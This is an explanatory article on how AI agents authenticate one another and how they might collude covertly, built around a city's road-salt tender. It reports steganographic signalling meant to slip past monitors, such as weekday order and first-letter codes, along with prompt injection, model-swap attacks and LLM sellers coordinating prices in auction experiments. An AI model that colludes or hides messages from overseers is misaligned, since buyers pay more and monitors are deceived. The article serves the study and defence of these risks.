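# Authentication and covert collusion between AI agents

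## Agents, principals, overseers and the messages between them

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a large language model, that acts for a person or organisation, called its principal. It might send messages, fill in forms or place orders. When agents of different principals deal with each other, each side needs to check that a message really comes from the identity it claims (authentication) and that the principal has granted the agent the authority it is using (delegation). Cryptography offers good tools for both. But keys, credentials and message fields can also help two agents find each other and pass hidden signals, which may harm the agents' own principals or someone outside the deal.

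### A city buys road salt

Suppose a city needs 1,000 tonnes of road salt and buys it through an online procurement platform. Two competing suppliers, A and B, each send an agent to bid. The city's own agent compares the offers and negotiates. The company that runs the platform carries the agents' messages and monitors them. Anyone entitled to monitor the messages is an overseer, whether a platform operator, a principal or a regulator.

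If the suppliers compete, A offers £60,000 and B offers £63,000. Before accepting A's offer, the city's agent needs to check that the agent making it acts for A, and that A has authorised it to sell 1,000 tonnes at that price. If A's sales manager set a limit of 500 tonnes, the city may have a worthless contract and no salt in January. A's agent also needs to check that it is dealing with the city, since an impostor could collect A's best price and pass it to B.

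Now suppose the two suppliers' agents coordinate their bids. A bids £72,000, B bids £78,000, and the city takes the cheaper offer. Both bids are well-formed and authentic, but the city has overpaid by a fifth. Competition authorities call B's move cover bidding, a practice that long predates AI agents. *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026), a policy paper by Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes a case in which the CMA fined ten construction firms more than £60 million in total. One firm had sent a rival its pricing document with the instruction to "go some 8% to 10% above this". The CMA cites research finding that bid rigging can raise prices by 20% or more, though estimates vary widely, and that authorities detect fewer than one in five cartels.

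The bidders need to exchange very little information for this to work. Information is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Two bits can pick out one of four possibilities, and *n* bits one of 2ⁿ. If both agents can already estimate what A will charge, the message "A wins this one" takes one bit. A markup for the losing bid, in whole percentages from 5 to 20, has sixteen possible values and takes four more. If A also has to send its price, to the nearest £100 and below £200,000, that takes another eleven. The total is sixteen bits, about what a computer uses to store two letters of plain English text. Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, starts from a similar example and notes that a shared convention about the phrasing of bids, their timing or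 the order of queries could carry the few bits required.

Some private suppliers already use agents like those in the example. Holland (2026), in *The Two-Sided Agentic Market in Enterprise Procurement*, reported that suppliers' agents first bid to buyers' agents on the sourcing platform Keelvar in December 2025, in 74 events. By July 2026 the monthly figure was 1,420 events, roughly 8% of that month's total. Holland runs Keelvar, so these are a vendor's figures for its own product. The suppliers' agents there also apply pricing rules that suppliers enter beforehand, so they have less room to improvise than an unconstrained language model would.

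The city's half is further off. Open Contracting Partnership's *AI in public procurement* (2026), a round-up of government projects, found cities such as Tempe and San Antonio using AI to draft tenders or review contracts, to support decisions that people still make. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can’t* (2026) reported that even companies whose agents already close deals are still working out how much authority to give them.

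### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, posed the underlying puzzle in 1983. Two accomplices are about to go to widely separated cells, and from then on they can communicate only through messages that the warden's trustees carry. The warden allows this because he hopes to fool at least one of them, with a message he has made up or a real one he has altered. He also suspects an escape plan, so he will carry only messages he can read in full. The prisoners accept. They have to coordinate somehow, and a line open to forgery is still worth having if they can recognise the forgeries. So they want proof that each message came from the other cell, and they want room in it for a plan that the warden cannot see while reading every word. (The prisoner's dilemma, in which two suspects each decide whether to betray the other, is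 a different problem.)

*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) traced the puzzle to schemes for verifying a ban on nuclear tests. The receiver of the reports had to know that they were genuine, and the "host", who passed them on, had to know that they contained only the agreed data.

Encryption can meet both demands. It uses a number, called a key, to scramble a message so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. For example, the sender of a 48-bit message can add sixteen zeros to the end and encrypt all 64 bits together. The receiver decrypts what arrives and rejects anything that does not end in sixteen zeros. A forger without the encryption key can only guess. Of the 2⁶⁴ possible ciphertexts, 2⁴⁸ decrypt to something acceptable, so a guess works about once in 2¹⁶, or 65,536, tries.

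The host must also be able to read these messages. If the same key encrypts and decrypts them, a host who can read messages can also forge them, so the parties hand over the key only after the exchange, and the host has to trust them until then. If encryption and decryption use different keys, the host can hold the decryption key from the start and read each message before forwarding it, without being able to forge one.

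Simmons then showed how a sender could cheat by secretly having two encryption keys, one standing for 0 and the other for 1. The host's key decrypts the output of either one to the same message, so the host finds exactly the message it expected and lets it through. The receiver knows both encryption keys, so it encrypts the recovered message with each and sees which result matches what arrived. This gives the receiver a hidden bit from the same ciphertext that proves the message genuine, even though the host made no mistake. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Digital signatures turned out to have room for much more than one hidden bit.

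### Keys, signatures and certificates

Agents on a platform would use a digital signature in place of the sixteen zeros. The signer has a pair of keys, a private key that stays secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signer uses the private key and the message to compute a signature, a string of bits sent with the message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, and without the private key it is not feasible to produce a signature that passes. If someone changes £60,000 to £66,000 in transit, the check fails.

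Most of the methods in the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), begin by computing a hash of the message. A hash function turns data of any length into a string of fixed length, often 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly construct an input to fit a given hash, or find two inputs that share one, so an agent can sign the short string instead of a long contract.

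A valid signature shows only that the holder of some private key signed the bid, and anybody can generate a key pair. NIST gives the example of a person who signs a message with a sound key and claims to be the President of the United States. B could claim to be A in the same way. To guard against this, a certification authority that both sides trust checks who owns a public key and signs a certificate binding the key to that owner. The city's agent then verifies two signatures, the authority's on the certificate and A's on the bid. It can also keep them so that a court can repeat the check if A later denies the offer.

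A dishonest bid can still pass authentication. For example, B's cover bid of £78,000 can carry a genuine signature, under a genuine certificate, from an agent with full authority to make it.

### Hiding the content and hiding the message

Signing keeps nothing secret. NIST's *digital signature*, a glossary entry, lists protection of authenticity and integrity among the things a signature provides and expressly leaves out confidentiality. If A wants to keep its price from B, its agent must encrypt the bid as well, for instance with a public key of the city's, so that only the city's matching private key can open it. (The city needs a separate key pair for this, because NIST's standard does not allow a signing pair to serve any other purpose.)

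Encryption hides the content of a message but not its existence. That makes it useless to the prisoners because, as the talk *Secret Collusion Among Generative AI Agents* tells the story, ciphertext does not look like language, and the warden sends anyone who uses it to solitary confinement. Steganography hides the existence of a secret message by putting it inside an innocent-looking text or file. The CMA, a competition regulator, raised the possibility in *AI and collusion* (2026) that AI agents might coordinate this way. It pointed to an experiment in which agents told not to share sensitive information learned to hide it in a harmless-looking message about the weather.

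In the salt platform example, suppose A's agent sends B's agent an encrypted file. The operator cannot read it, but can see that two rivals are exchanging something in the middle of a tender, and can ask what it is. Now suppose A's agent instead posts a delivery note, visible to all bidders, offering "Tuesday or Thursday", where "Thursday or Tuesday" would have meant that B should win. The order of the weekdays carries one bit of information, but the operator, who can read the whole note, sees nothing to ask about.

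B's agent can read that bit only because it knows the convention. A hidden message needs a shared resource, such as a key, a convention or a common model, that lets the partner read what an outsider cannot. *Secret Collusion among AI Agents* (Motwani, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2024) sets out what different methods require. At a minimum, the partners must agree on which symbols count and on the rules for encoding and decoding. The most secure methods also need a one-time pad, a string of random key material that the partners share in advance and use once. The prisoners could have settled all this before their arrest. Two agents that have never met may still be able to use the simpler methods, if each arrives by reasoning at the same obvious code.

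### Where the prison stops fitting

Motwani and colleagues applied the prisoners' problem to AI agents with few changes. A single monitor watches the channels. It may only read messages (a passive monitor) or also insert them (an active monitor), as Simmons's warden does. It may see only the messages (a message-only monitor) or also the agents' internal states. Agents may encrypt messages as long as the monitor can decrypt them, which is essentially the arrangement the test-ban host had.

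Agents lack the prisoners' motive of escape, but Motwani and colleagues use simple algebra to show why they might still collude in secret. Let an agent's objective be *g* + *h*, where *g* scores its main goal and *h* scores compliance with the rules. Colluding raises *g*, and it lowers *h* only if the agent is caught. Suppose A's salt costs £55,000, so that an honest sale at £60,000 earns £5,000 and a rigged one at £72,000 earns £17,000. If the penalty for discovery is £50,000, then in thousands of pounds honest bidding scores 5, open collusion scores −33 and secret collusion scores 17. Honest bidding beats open collusion only because the penalty exceeds the gain from colluding, a condition that the paper's general argument needs but does not state. The argument does not require an agent that intends to deceive anyone, but it does require one that can find a workable code, and it does not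 show how likely that is.

The warden is harder to carry over. Simmons's warden holds both prisoners, controls the only line between them and wants one thing. On the platform several parties share his job, and they see and want different things:

| Party | What it can read | What price-fixing means for it |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | Its own agent's instructions, logs and messages | Higher profit, unless someone finds out |
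| Supplier B | The same, for its own agent | Higher profit, unless someone finds out |
| The city | The bids and its own agent's conversations | A higher bill |
| Platform operator | Messages on the platform, but no supplier's model | No direct loss, some risk to its reputation |
| Competition regulator | Records it obtains, often long afterwards | An offence to investigate |

Ghanem considers the central difficulty to be that no principal can look inside another principal's models, so any realistic monitor has to work from outward behaviour, often only part of it. Incentives add to the difficulty, because A is best placed to inspect its own agent but profits if that agent is fixing prices. If the agent is instead leaking A's lowest acceptable price to the city's agent, A would want to know, while the city gains from the leak. Who should act as the warden therefore depends on whom the hidden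 message hurts.

A tender also differs from Simmons's prison in that encryption is ordinary good conduct rather than evidence of guilt, since A has to keep its price from B until the deadline. An operator that banned encryption to prevent secret deals could end up showing the bidders each other's prices. The warden is the forger in Simmons's story, but on a platform a rival or an outsider is more likely to impersonate an agent. An operator that kept copies of the agents' private keys could also forge bids, and everyone would have to trust it not to.

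By Holland's figures, half of the events on Keelvar in mid-2026 finished within about two hours of launch, and at that speed software will do much of the reading. Even reading one tender closely may not help much, because a cover bid can be complete, professional and carefully priced. The CMA observes that a procurement team looking at a single contract may have no reason to connect such a bid with the winning one. The pattern may show only across many tenders and several buyers, and public bodies in Britain do not routinely collect losing bids in a searchable form.

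## What one agent can prove to another

Before the city's agent can ask whether a price is rigged, it has to know who is offering the salt and whether the offer binds anyone. It helps to separate five claims that developers often group under "identity", because an agent can prove one and fail to prove another.

### Five things an agent might establish

Identity links an agent to a named party that others can hold accountable, such as supplier A. The usual evidence is a certificate for a public key and proof that the agent holds the matching private key. Authentication doesn't show what kind of program is using the key or how many programs share it. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, a survey of the field, note that one agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once. If A gives every copy the same key, the city can tell that a bid came from A but not which copy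 sent it.

Authority is what the principal allows the agent to do. An agent can show its authority with a verifiable delegation from the principal or another agent. For example, A's sales manager might sign a statement that the holder of a certain key may sell up to 1,000 tonnes of road salt until Friday. The statement does not show that the sales manager has the power to bind A, or that A has not withdrawn the grant. It also does not stop the agent from making bad decisions within those limits.

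Integrity means that a message arrived as its sender wrote it. A digital signature on the message is good evidence of that, but it is no evidence that the message is true, since A's agent can sign a false delivery date.

The city may also want to know what software it is dealing with, including the model, tools and standing instructions (the system prompt). The agent can provide this through attestation, which is signed evidence of what software, model or configuration it is running. An attestation is only as reliable as whoever took the measurement. Even an accurate attestation is a weak guide to behaviour because, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, the same model can give different answers to the same input.

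Finally, an agent can show a record of past conduct, such as signed logs, completed contracts or test results. Even a genuine record can mislead, because its owner may have left out bad entries or switched to a new key to hide a poor history. And if the model has since been replaced, the record describes a different model's conduct.

None of this shows that an agent is loyal to its principal. Suppose A's agent has a valid certificate, stays within its delegated limits, signs every message, runs the exact model A approved and has completed fifty contracts with no recorded misconduct. It could still hint to the city that A would settle for £57,000. The record of past conduct comes closest to evidence of loyalty, but it contains only what somebody noticed.

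### A handshake between the buyer's agent and the supplier's

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) is an open standard that lets agents from different companies find each other and exchange tasks. Suppose the city's agent uses it to ask A for a quote.

It starts by fetching A's Agent Card. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, now at version 1.0.0, requires every agent that accepts requests to make one available. The card is a file listing the agent's name, provider and skills, the address where others should send it work, and the kinds of credentials it accepts. Clients can look for it at a standard location on the provider's website.

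A may also sign the card. A's software sets aside the signature field, puts the remaining fields in a fixed order and strips out optional spaces, so that the same content always produces the same bytes, and then signs those bytes. The city's agent prepares the card it received in the same way and checks the signature against the result. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), describes an attack called shadowing, in which someone copies a trusted card and changes only the address, so that the work goes to them. Signing defeats this attack because the altered card no longer matches A's signature.

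Card signing works as a defence only if both sides use it. The specification makes signing optional and recommends checking at least one signature before trusting a card. In the agent framework AG2, a server signs its card when the developer supplies a signer, according to the framework's *Card Signing* documentation.

The city's agent should also take A's public key from a source it already trusts, such as the details A filed when it registered as a supplier. A card can include a link to the key that verifies it, so an impostor can forge a card that links to its own key, and the forged card will pass. Ghumare likewise says that a signature protects the card's integrity, but the client still has to decide whether to deal with the organisation behind the key.

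Anyone can copy a public card, so the city's agent next checks that the program at the other end holds A's private key now. A2A relies for this on ordinary web security. The connection runs over TLS, the protocol behind secure websites, and the city's agent can check the server's certificate. That ties the connection to A's web domain, but not to a key that belongs to the agent itself. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDID*, specify a check at the level of the agent:

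1. The city's agent sends a nonce, a random number that it uses only once.
2. A's agent puts the nonce in a package with its credentials, signs the package and returns it.
3. The city's agent looks up the public key of A's agent and checks the signature and the nonce. An old recording fails because it contains an old nonce.
4. It checks that an issuer it trusts signed each credential, that each one describes this agent and not another, and that none has expired.

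The signed reply should also name the city and the tender. Otherwise an impostor could pose as a buyer to A and as A to the city, forward the city's nonce to A's agent, and return the genuine answer to the city. A also needs to check who is asking before it reveals a price. The A2A Protocol requires an agent to authenticate every request it receives, and the city's agent supplies credentials that it obtained beforehand through a separate channel.

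Once the city's agent has verified that it is talking to A's agent, it checks what that agent may sell. *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, in which a delegation is a token made of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the chain creates the first block, which sets out what the holder may do, a spending limit, an expiry time and how many times holders may pass the authority on. Each agent that passes it on adds a block that names the recipient, narrows the permissions and gives a purpose in a text field, which could also hold a hidden signal. Verification fails if a block allows more than the one before it.

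In the salt tender, A's sales manager might authorise a sales agent to sell up to 1,000 tonnes to any public body this month. The sales agent might then authorise a bidding agent to sell up to 1,000 tonnes to this city by Friday. The city's agent checks every signature in the chain, confirms that the last authorisation was issued to the key that answered its challenge, and compares the offer with the limits. If the manager had allowed only 500 tonnes, the city would find out before signing instead of in January.

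The city's agent must read the limits A writes into the token to check them, so a rule against selling below £57,000 would reveal A's lowest price. A can put the quantity and the deadline in the token and keep the price floor in its own software, but the city will then want A to agree to be bound by any price A's agent signs.

A limit can also fail when an agent makes two deals at once. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the vendor ChainIT, gives the example of two payment requests that are checked against the same balance at the same moment. Each request passes, although their total exceeds the limit. A's agent could sell the same 1,000 tonnes of salt to two cities in the same minute, and both cities would see a valid token. To prevent this, A's system has to reserve the salt before the agent signs, as ChainIT's design reserves funds.

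The remaining danger is that the evidence goes stale. Suppose A dismisses the sales manager on Wednesday and withdraws the grant. The token doesn't expire until Friday, and its signatures still verify. The city's agent can learn of the change only by asking a source that A keeps up to date, or by waiting for the token to expire. The A2A Protocol forbids clients to verify a card with an expired or revoked key, but that helps only if the client knows about the revocation, and clients may use stored copies of cards. Short expiry times limit the damage but require frequent renewals. Blackburn and colleagues match the check to the risk, so a low-risk payment can rely on a recent stored status while a risky one needs a live check. For a £60,000 contract, the city's agent should probably check that the grant is still valid before it negotiates and again as it accepts.

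### Whom the city has to trust

Every design for this kind of checking asks the verifier to take somebody's word. They differ mainly in whose.

Many companies already issue certificates to their running programs, or workloads. The best-known standard for this is SPIFFE (the Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone). A service inside the company inspects a program, including the machine it runs on and the account it runs under, and then issues it a short-lived certificate. Two programs can each present such a certificate when they connect, which is called mutual TLS. Prakash lists Uber, Stripe and Netflix among the companies using SPIFFE in production, and Otsuka and colleagues rate it the most mature option for authentication. They add that it authenticates "the container and not the content", meaning that the certificate identifies a trusted process but doesn't show what the process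 will do. The city would also have to trust A's internal systems to issue certificates only to the right programs.

OAuth, the system behind buttons such as "sign in with Google", shifts the trust to an authorisation server, which asks a user or company for permission and then issues a token for limited access. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), the main standard for connecting agents to tools and data, uses OAuth. Suppose the city keeps its tender documents on an MCP server. When A's agent asks for a file, the server refuses and directs it to the city's authorisation server. Someone with an account there approves the request, and the agent receives a token and asks again with the token attached.

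Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), whose current revision dates from 28 July, requires an agent to say which server it wants a token for. The server must reject any token meant for another server and must not pass tokens on. Without these rules, a dishonest tool server could take the token it received from A's agent and use it at A's bank. Tabata's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (2026) explains what the July revision tightened. Because an agent may deal with many authorisation servers, it must now check the issuer's name whenever a reply includes one, and it must not reuse credentials from one authorisation server at another. However, authorisation servers need not yet include their name, and if one neither includes it nor advertises that it will, the agent proceeds without the check. Authorisation as a whole remains optional in MCP.

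OAuth suits a single step, in which one party lets one program use one service. Prakash objects that when an agent exchanges its token for another to delegate further, the new token has no record of the original chain, and that only the authorisation server can narrow the permissions. The first objection is a little too strong, because tokens can include a field that names who is acting for whom, as Otsuka and colleagues note. But they too find no deployed standard for verifying a chain of several such steps.

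Decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, are meant to remove the central registry. The owner of a DID creates it and publishes a document containing its public keys. AgentDID keeps these documents on a blockchain. Separately, issuers sign verifiable credentials, statements about the agent such as which model it uses or how it scored on a benchmark. The city's agent still needs a list of issuers it trusts, and Xu and colleagues assume in their security proof that issuers and the people who set up agents behave correctly. They tested the system on Sepolia, a practice network for the Ethereum blockchain, where operations took seconds and cost less than a dollar in fees. That is fast enough for a two-hour tender, but slow for agents that call each other many times a minute.

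AIP's narrowing tokens need neither a blockchain nor a call to an authorisation server, because anyone with the right public keys can verify the whole chain. This improves on macaroons, an older kind of token that holders can also narrow. Checking a macaroon requires the secret that made it, so anyone who can check one can also forge one, much as in Simmons's first scheme for the test-ban host. With AIP, the city has to trust whoever signed the first block and whoever controls A's web domain, where A publishes its keys. An intruder who took over the domain could replace the entire key document and sign it with a new key. Prakash writes that the document's signature would still reveal tampering, but this is true only for a verifier who already knows A's key.

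Prakash reports that the software rejected all 600 attempted attacks, which fell into six categories. Only the chained design could catch attacks in two of these categories, excessive delegation depth and audit evasion. The tests cover tokens that break the rules but don't cover the misuse of valid tokens.

Two further designs try to verify what is using the key. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an identity card with separate signatures for an agent's developer, code package, operator and deployment context. An attacker who takes over the operator's systems could not then pass off a different code package as the approved one. The card covers the model and prompt only insofar as they belong to one of those four parts. *InterSAGE* is a position paper that leaves proofs, benchmarks and deployment experience to later publications.

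*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) describes a way to check an agent's model and prompt directly. Each company runs its own certificate authority and exchanges public keys with its partners, so there is no common authority above them. A's authority writes the approved model, the list of tools and a hash of the system prompt into the agent's identity token. With every request, the machine running the agent sends a signed report of what is running now, and the city compares the report with the token.

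| Design | Whom the city must trust | State of use |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE, mutual TLS | A's certificate service and the systems that inspect A's programs | In wide production use, mostly within companies |
| OAuth tokens | The authorisation server | In wide production use, optional in MCP |
| AgentDID | The issuers of credentials, whoever set up the agent, the blockchain | Prototype on a test network |
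| AIP | The first signer in the chain, whoever controls A's domain | Reference software in Python and Rust |
| InterSAGE | The signers of each part of the card, the system that guards the agent's key | Proposal, no reported tests |
| ATI | A's certificate authority and the machine that runs A's agent | Open-source package, tests in simulation |

AIP and ATI both add so little delay that speed is unlikely to matter when choosing between them. AIP added about 2.4 milliseconds in a working multi-agent system, less than 0.1% of the total time. ATI's checks took about 0.174 milliseconds per request.

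### Official standards and actual use

The deployed designs rest on older web standards, and the standards written for agents are mostly unfinished. Otsuka and colleagues reported in April 2026 that NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a concept paper with five areas of focus but no guidance on implementation, and that its AI centre, CAISI, had started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard built on OAuth, had proposed "on-behalf-of" tokens, which identify an agent as acting for a user instead of letting it impersonate the user. The proposal relies on asking people for consent, and Otsuka and colleagues doubt that people could keep up with the number of requests agents would generate.

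In early 2026, Prakash counted four drafts on agent identity at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards. One of them, AIMS, combines SPIFFE, OAuth and related work into a single scheme, but its security section was still a "TODO". Some of the underlying standards are also unfinished. The July revision of MCP cites OAuth 2.1 as a draft, and in autumn 2026 Nguyen and Husain built their tokens on two IETF drafts for workload credentials, both at revision 02. The format they used for reporting what a machine is running is finished, and the IETF published it in 2025.

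Companies are already adopting A2A. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reported in April that Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business had built the protocol into their platforms. A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation in August, and the foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) mentions production use in supply chains and financial services. Both organisations promote the protocol, and this evidence of adoption doesn't show how many users sign their cards or check signatures.

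There is little evidence on how agents authenticate in practice. In a 2025 scan cited by Prakash, the security company Knostic found no authentication on any of about 2,000 MCP servers. MCP's authorisation rules have changed since, so the scan is not an estimate of current practice. More recent figures, which Otsuka and colleagues cited in April 2026, cover organisations rather than servers. Only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right, while 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends to access a service. When several agents share one, a stolen key exposes all of them, and the service cannot identify which agent made a request.

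### When the model changes under the same key

A sceptic might object that all these methods identify a key, not an agent. A can replace its model or rewrite the system prompt overnight and still sign the next morning's bid with the same key. The system behind a key can therefore change completely overnight, which a person's character rarely does.

This matters little for enforcing a contract. The city wants to hold A to its price, and A owes the salt whichever model wrote the offer. It matters much more if the city is relying on a safety test or a good record, because that evidence may concern a model that A no longer uses. The objection seems right in that case, and a certificate doesn't resolve it.

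Nguyen and Husain tested the problem in a simulated federation of admissions, financial-aid and records agents from eight universities. They devised 14 attacks, ran each with five wordings on five language models, repeated every combination three times, and had a panel of models judge whether the system had stopped the attack. In one attack they secretly replaced an agent's model but kept its key and certificate. The new model did its job, and the defences based on identity caught none of the swaps. When the system compared the running model with the approved one, it caught all of them. When they instead rewrote the system prompt, the attack failed 27% of the time without defences, because some models refused the harmful instruction. It failed every time when the system checked the prompt.

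Across all 14 attacks, the share stopped rose from 43% to 84%, though some of the values behind those totals were inferred from how the checks work rather than measured in trials. On the 11 attacks that Nguyen and Husain measured throughout, the share rose similarly, from 40% to 80%.

The perfect scores for attestation are weaker evidence than they might appear, because the whole simulation ran as a single process on one computer, and the check compared the current setting with a stored one inside that process. An equality test should catch every mismatch. The software that Nguyen and Husain released also covers a harder case, in which A's machine sends the city a signed report, but their experiments did not test it. They acknowledge that a compromised machine could sign a false report. The risk is greater in a tender, because A controls the machine and may profit from what its agent is hiding.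 Special hardware that measures software and signs the result would make a false report harder to produce, but the prototype does not include it. If A rents its model from an AI company over the internet, A's hardware could not measure the model, and the city would need evidence from that company.

In Xu and colleagues' scheme, the issuer sends the agent a fresh prompt before issuing a credential and checks the answer for a watermark, a statistical pattern that the claimed model leaves in its text. Later, another agent can give it a small task, such as summarising a passage, fetching the date and computing a hash, to check whether the agent and its tools are working. These tests show that the agent returned the right answers but not what produced them, since a dishonest agent could forward the questions to the genuine model and use a different one for everything else.

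The check of an agent's context has a similar weakness. Both agents compute a hash of the conversation so far, A's agent signs its result, and the city's agent compares the two. A mismatch shows that A's agent has lost track of the conversation. But A's agent holds its own key, so it can sign the expected hash while also working from instructions that the city has never seen. The security proof doesn't cover this case, because it treats a false report of the context as requiring a forged signature.

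An agent's behaviour can also change while its key, model and system prompt stay the same. In prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a line in a delivery schedule telling the agent to reveal its lowest price. An attestation of the approved setup remains accurate even while the agent follows those instructions. In Nguyen and Husain's experiments, 51% of injection attacks were stopped with no defences and 52% with all of them.

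Their collusion test had much the same result, 31% before and 32% after. One request combined a student's financial-aid data from one university office with grades from another to build a profile. The agents had valid keys and approved software. The system could flag the request for later review but could not block it, because a legitimate task involving both offices looks identical.

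## When coordination between agents counts as collusion

A collusive request can look just like a legitimate one, as in Nguyen and Husain's test. What makes it collusion must then lie outside the messages, for instance in the rules the agents act under or in who gets hurt. Definitions of collusion differ on which of these factors matter.

### What the definitions require

Motwani and colleagues define collusion as coordination that departs from the rules the system's designer intended, at the expense of the system's integrity. It becomes secret collusion when the agents hide their communication with steganography. This definition depends mainly on whether a rule was broken. It works well when one company builds all the agents, but the salt tender has no single designer. A and B each told their own agent to earn as much as possible, and the platform operator wrote the bidding rules. A price-fixing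 deal breaks the operator's rules but may be what A and B want.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, treats collusion more broadly, as undesirable cooperation. It contrasts this with failures in which agents should cooperate but don't. This definition covers harm to outsiders as well as to principals, but it leaves open who decides what is desirable.

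Two papers on market experiments define collusion in still other ways. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) defines it as secretive cooperation that harms another party. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024, last revised August 2026) counts any case in which learning algorithms produce prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to. This second definition depends only on the outcome, so it requires neither secrecy nor an agreement.

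In American competition law, the first question is whether there was an agreement. Glad, who leads criminal enforcement of competition law at the US Department of Justice, described in a May 2026 speech, *Old Crime, New Code*, how courts handle rivals that all use the same pricing software. Each rival has a contract with the vendor, like spokes meeting at a hub, and the cases depend on whether there is also a rim, meaning an agreement among the rivals themselves. The law prohibits agreements to fix prices or rig bids because they hurt customers, but a court can condemn one without an elaborate study of the market, and a prosecutor does not have to measure the harm first.

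Secrecy is a poor test of collusion, because honest bidders also keep their prices secret from each other and agents can collude openly. If A and B announce on the platform that neither will sell below £72,000, the city pays as much as it would if they had arranged this in coded messages. Agrawal and colleagues drop secrecy as a criterion when they measure collusion, and look for open or tacit coordination together with prices above the competitive level. Secrecy is still useful as evidence, because agents often have a reason for hiding a message from the overseer.

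A two-part test handles these cases better. Agents collude when their coordination both harms a principal or third party and breaks the rules they act under. Those rules have to include the law and the platform's terms, because two principals who both want a cartel will not forbid their agents from forming one. Harm has to include what the agreement would cause if it worked, because otherwise the test would exclude cartels that fail.

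### Agreeing in the open

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) separates three forms of collusion by what an overseer could see. Agents can agree openly in words, pass instructions through a private code, or reach the same result because of their incentives while their messages stay neutral.

The experiment by Agrawal and colleagues mostly shows open agreement. They simulated a metals market in which five selling agents and five buying agents traded for 30 rounds. A lot cost each seller $80 and was worth $100 to each buyer, so the researchers used the midpoint, $90, as the competitive price. In each round an agent could name one price and trade one lot. The market matched the highest bids with the lowest asking prices, and each pair traded at the average of the two. In the main comparison every agent ran on GPT-4.1,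 an OpenAI model from 2025, and was told to earn as much as possible for its company. The sellers could send one another a message each round in ten sessions, but not in the other ten. The instructions did not suggest using the messages to fix prices.

Sellers that could message each other coordinated more, according to a second model that scored their private reasoning. Their asking prices also stayed above $90 and moved closer together. The effect on trades was less clear. The average trade price was $90.52 with messages and $87.71 without, while total profit was lower with messages, at about $451 against $613. The 95% confidence intervals overlap for both measures. A rough calculation from these averages suggests that sellers with messages made little more than half as many sales as those without, presumably because they held out for prices that buyers refused.

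This is good evidence that agents will coordinate if they have a channel for it, but weak evidence that they profit. It also shows why a definition of collusion should not require the colluders to gain. Each unsold lot cost buyers and sellers a combined $20 in gains from trade, so the sellers' own principals may have been worse off too.

These sellers had no explicit rule against fixing prices, so the breach has to be of competition law. In another set of sessions, Agrawal and colleagues added a rule by warning the sellers that any seller caught colluding would lose its licence. They also had an overseer agent score the messages from 1 to 4. The average trade price fell to $86.24. In other sessions, the sellers instead received a message from their chief executive threatening to decommission them if they did not keep up their profit margins. The price rose to $96.26, and adding the overseer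 lowered it only to $96.16. The researchers acknowledge that the threat may have raised the price without any coordination, since it gave each seller its own reason not to lower its price.

### Agreeing in code

When the overseer gave a score of 4, the experiment limited all sellers to messages of five characters or fewer for the rest of the session. Some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single characters such as "~" and "↓", which Agrawal and colleagues interpreted as suggestions to hold or lower prices. An outsider could guess what a downward arrow means in a market, so these messages fall between open agreement and a private code.

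Denamganaï added a fully private code to a smaller version of the same auction, with three sellers and three buyers. Denamganaï privately told two of the sellers that the first letter of one seller's message would signal what the other should do with its price. For example, a message beginning with S meant "hold". The third seller saw an ordinary remark about the market. Denamganaï supplied this code to test a way of detecting it, so the experiment shows what such collusion looks like but not whether agents would invent it.

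### High prices without a message

Prices can also rise when agents have no way to communicate. Fish and colleagues placed two pricing agents in a two-firm market for 300 periods. In each period, both agents set a price, then received both prices and their own sales and profit. They couldn't exchange messages, and neither was told that its rival was also a computer program. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit.

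The simulated customers bought one of the two products or nothing. A firm charging price *p* sold 100*x*/(*x* + *y* + 1) units, where *x* = e^((2 − *p*)/0.25) and *y* was the same expression for its rival's price. Each unit cost 1 to make. If each firm picks its best price given the other's, ignoring later periods, both charge 1.47 and earn about 22 per period. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium, and it is the competitive benchmark here. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge 1.92 and earn about 34 from each.

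A firm can gain in the short run by undercutting the monopoly price. By the same formula, a firm that cut its price from 1.92 to 1.60 while its rival did nothing would earn about 40 in that period, and the rival's profit would fall to about 17. A firm that cares only about its own profit will still keep the monopoly price if it expects the rival to respond with its own cuts, which would leave both worse off.

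Fish and colleagues ran the experiment 21 times with each of two prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4. Both prompts led to prices above 1.47. One prompt stressed profit a second time and produced profits close to the monopoly level. The other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more and produced an average price of 1.69. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with the profit-stressing prompt and GPT-5.2, which had come out two months earlier. The average price over the last 50 periods was 1.79 and the median 1.72. They found similar behaviour in repeated auctions with two bidders, which are closer to the salt tender.

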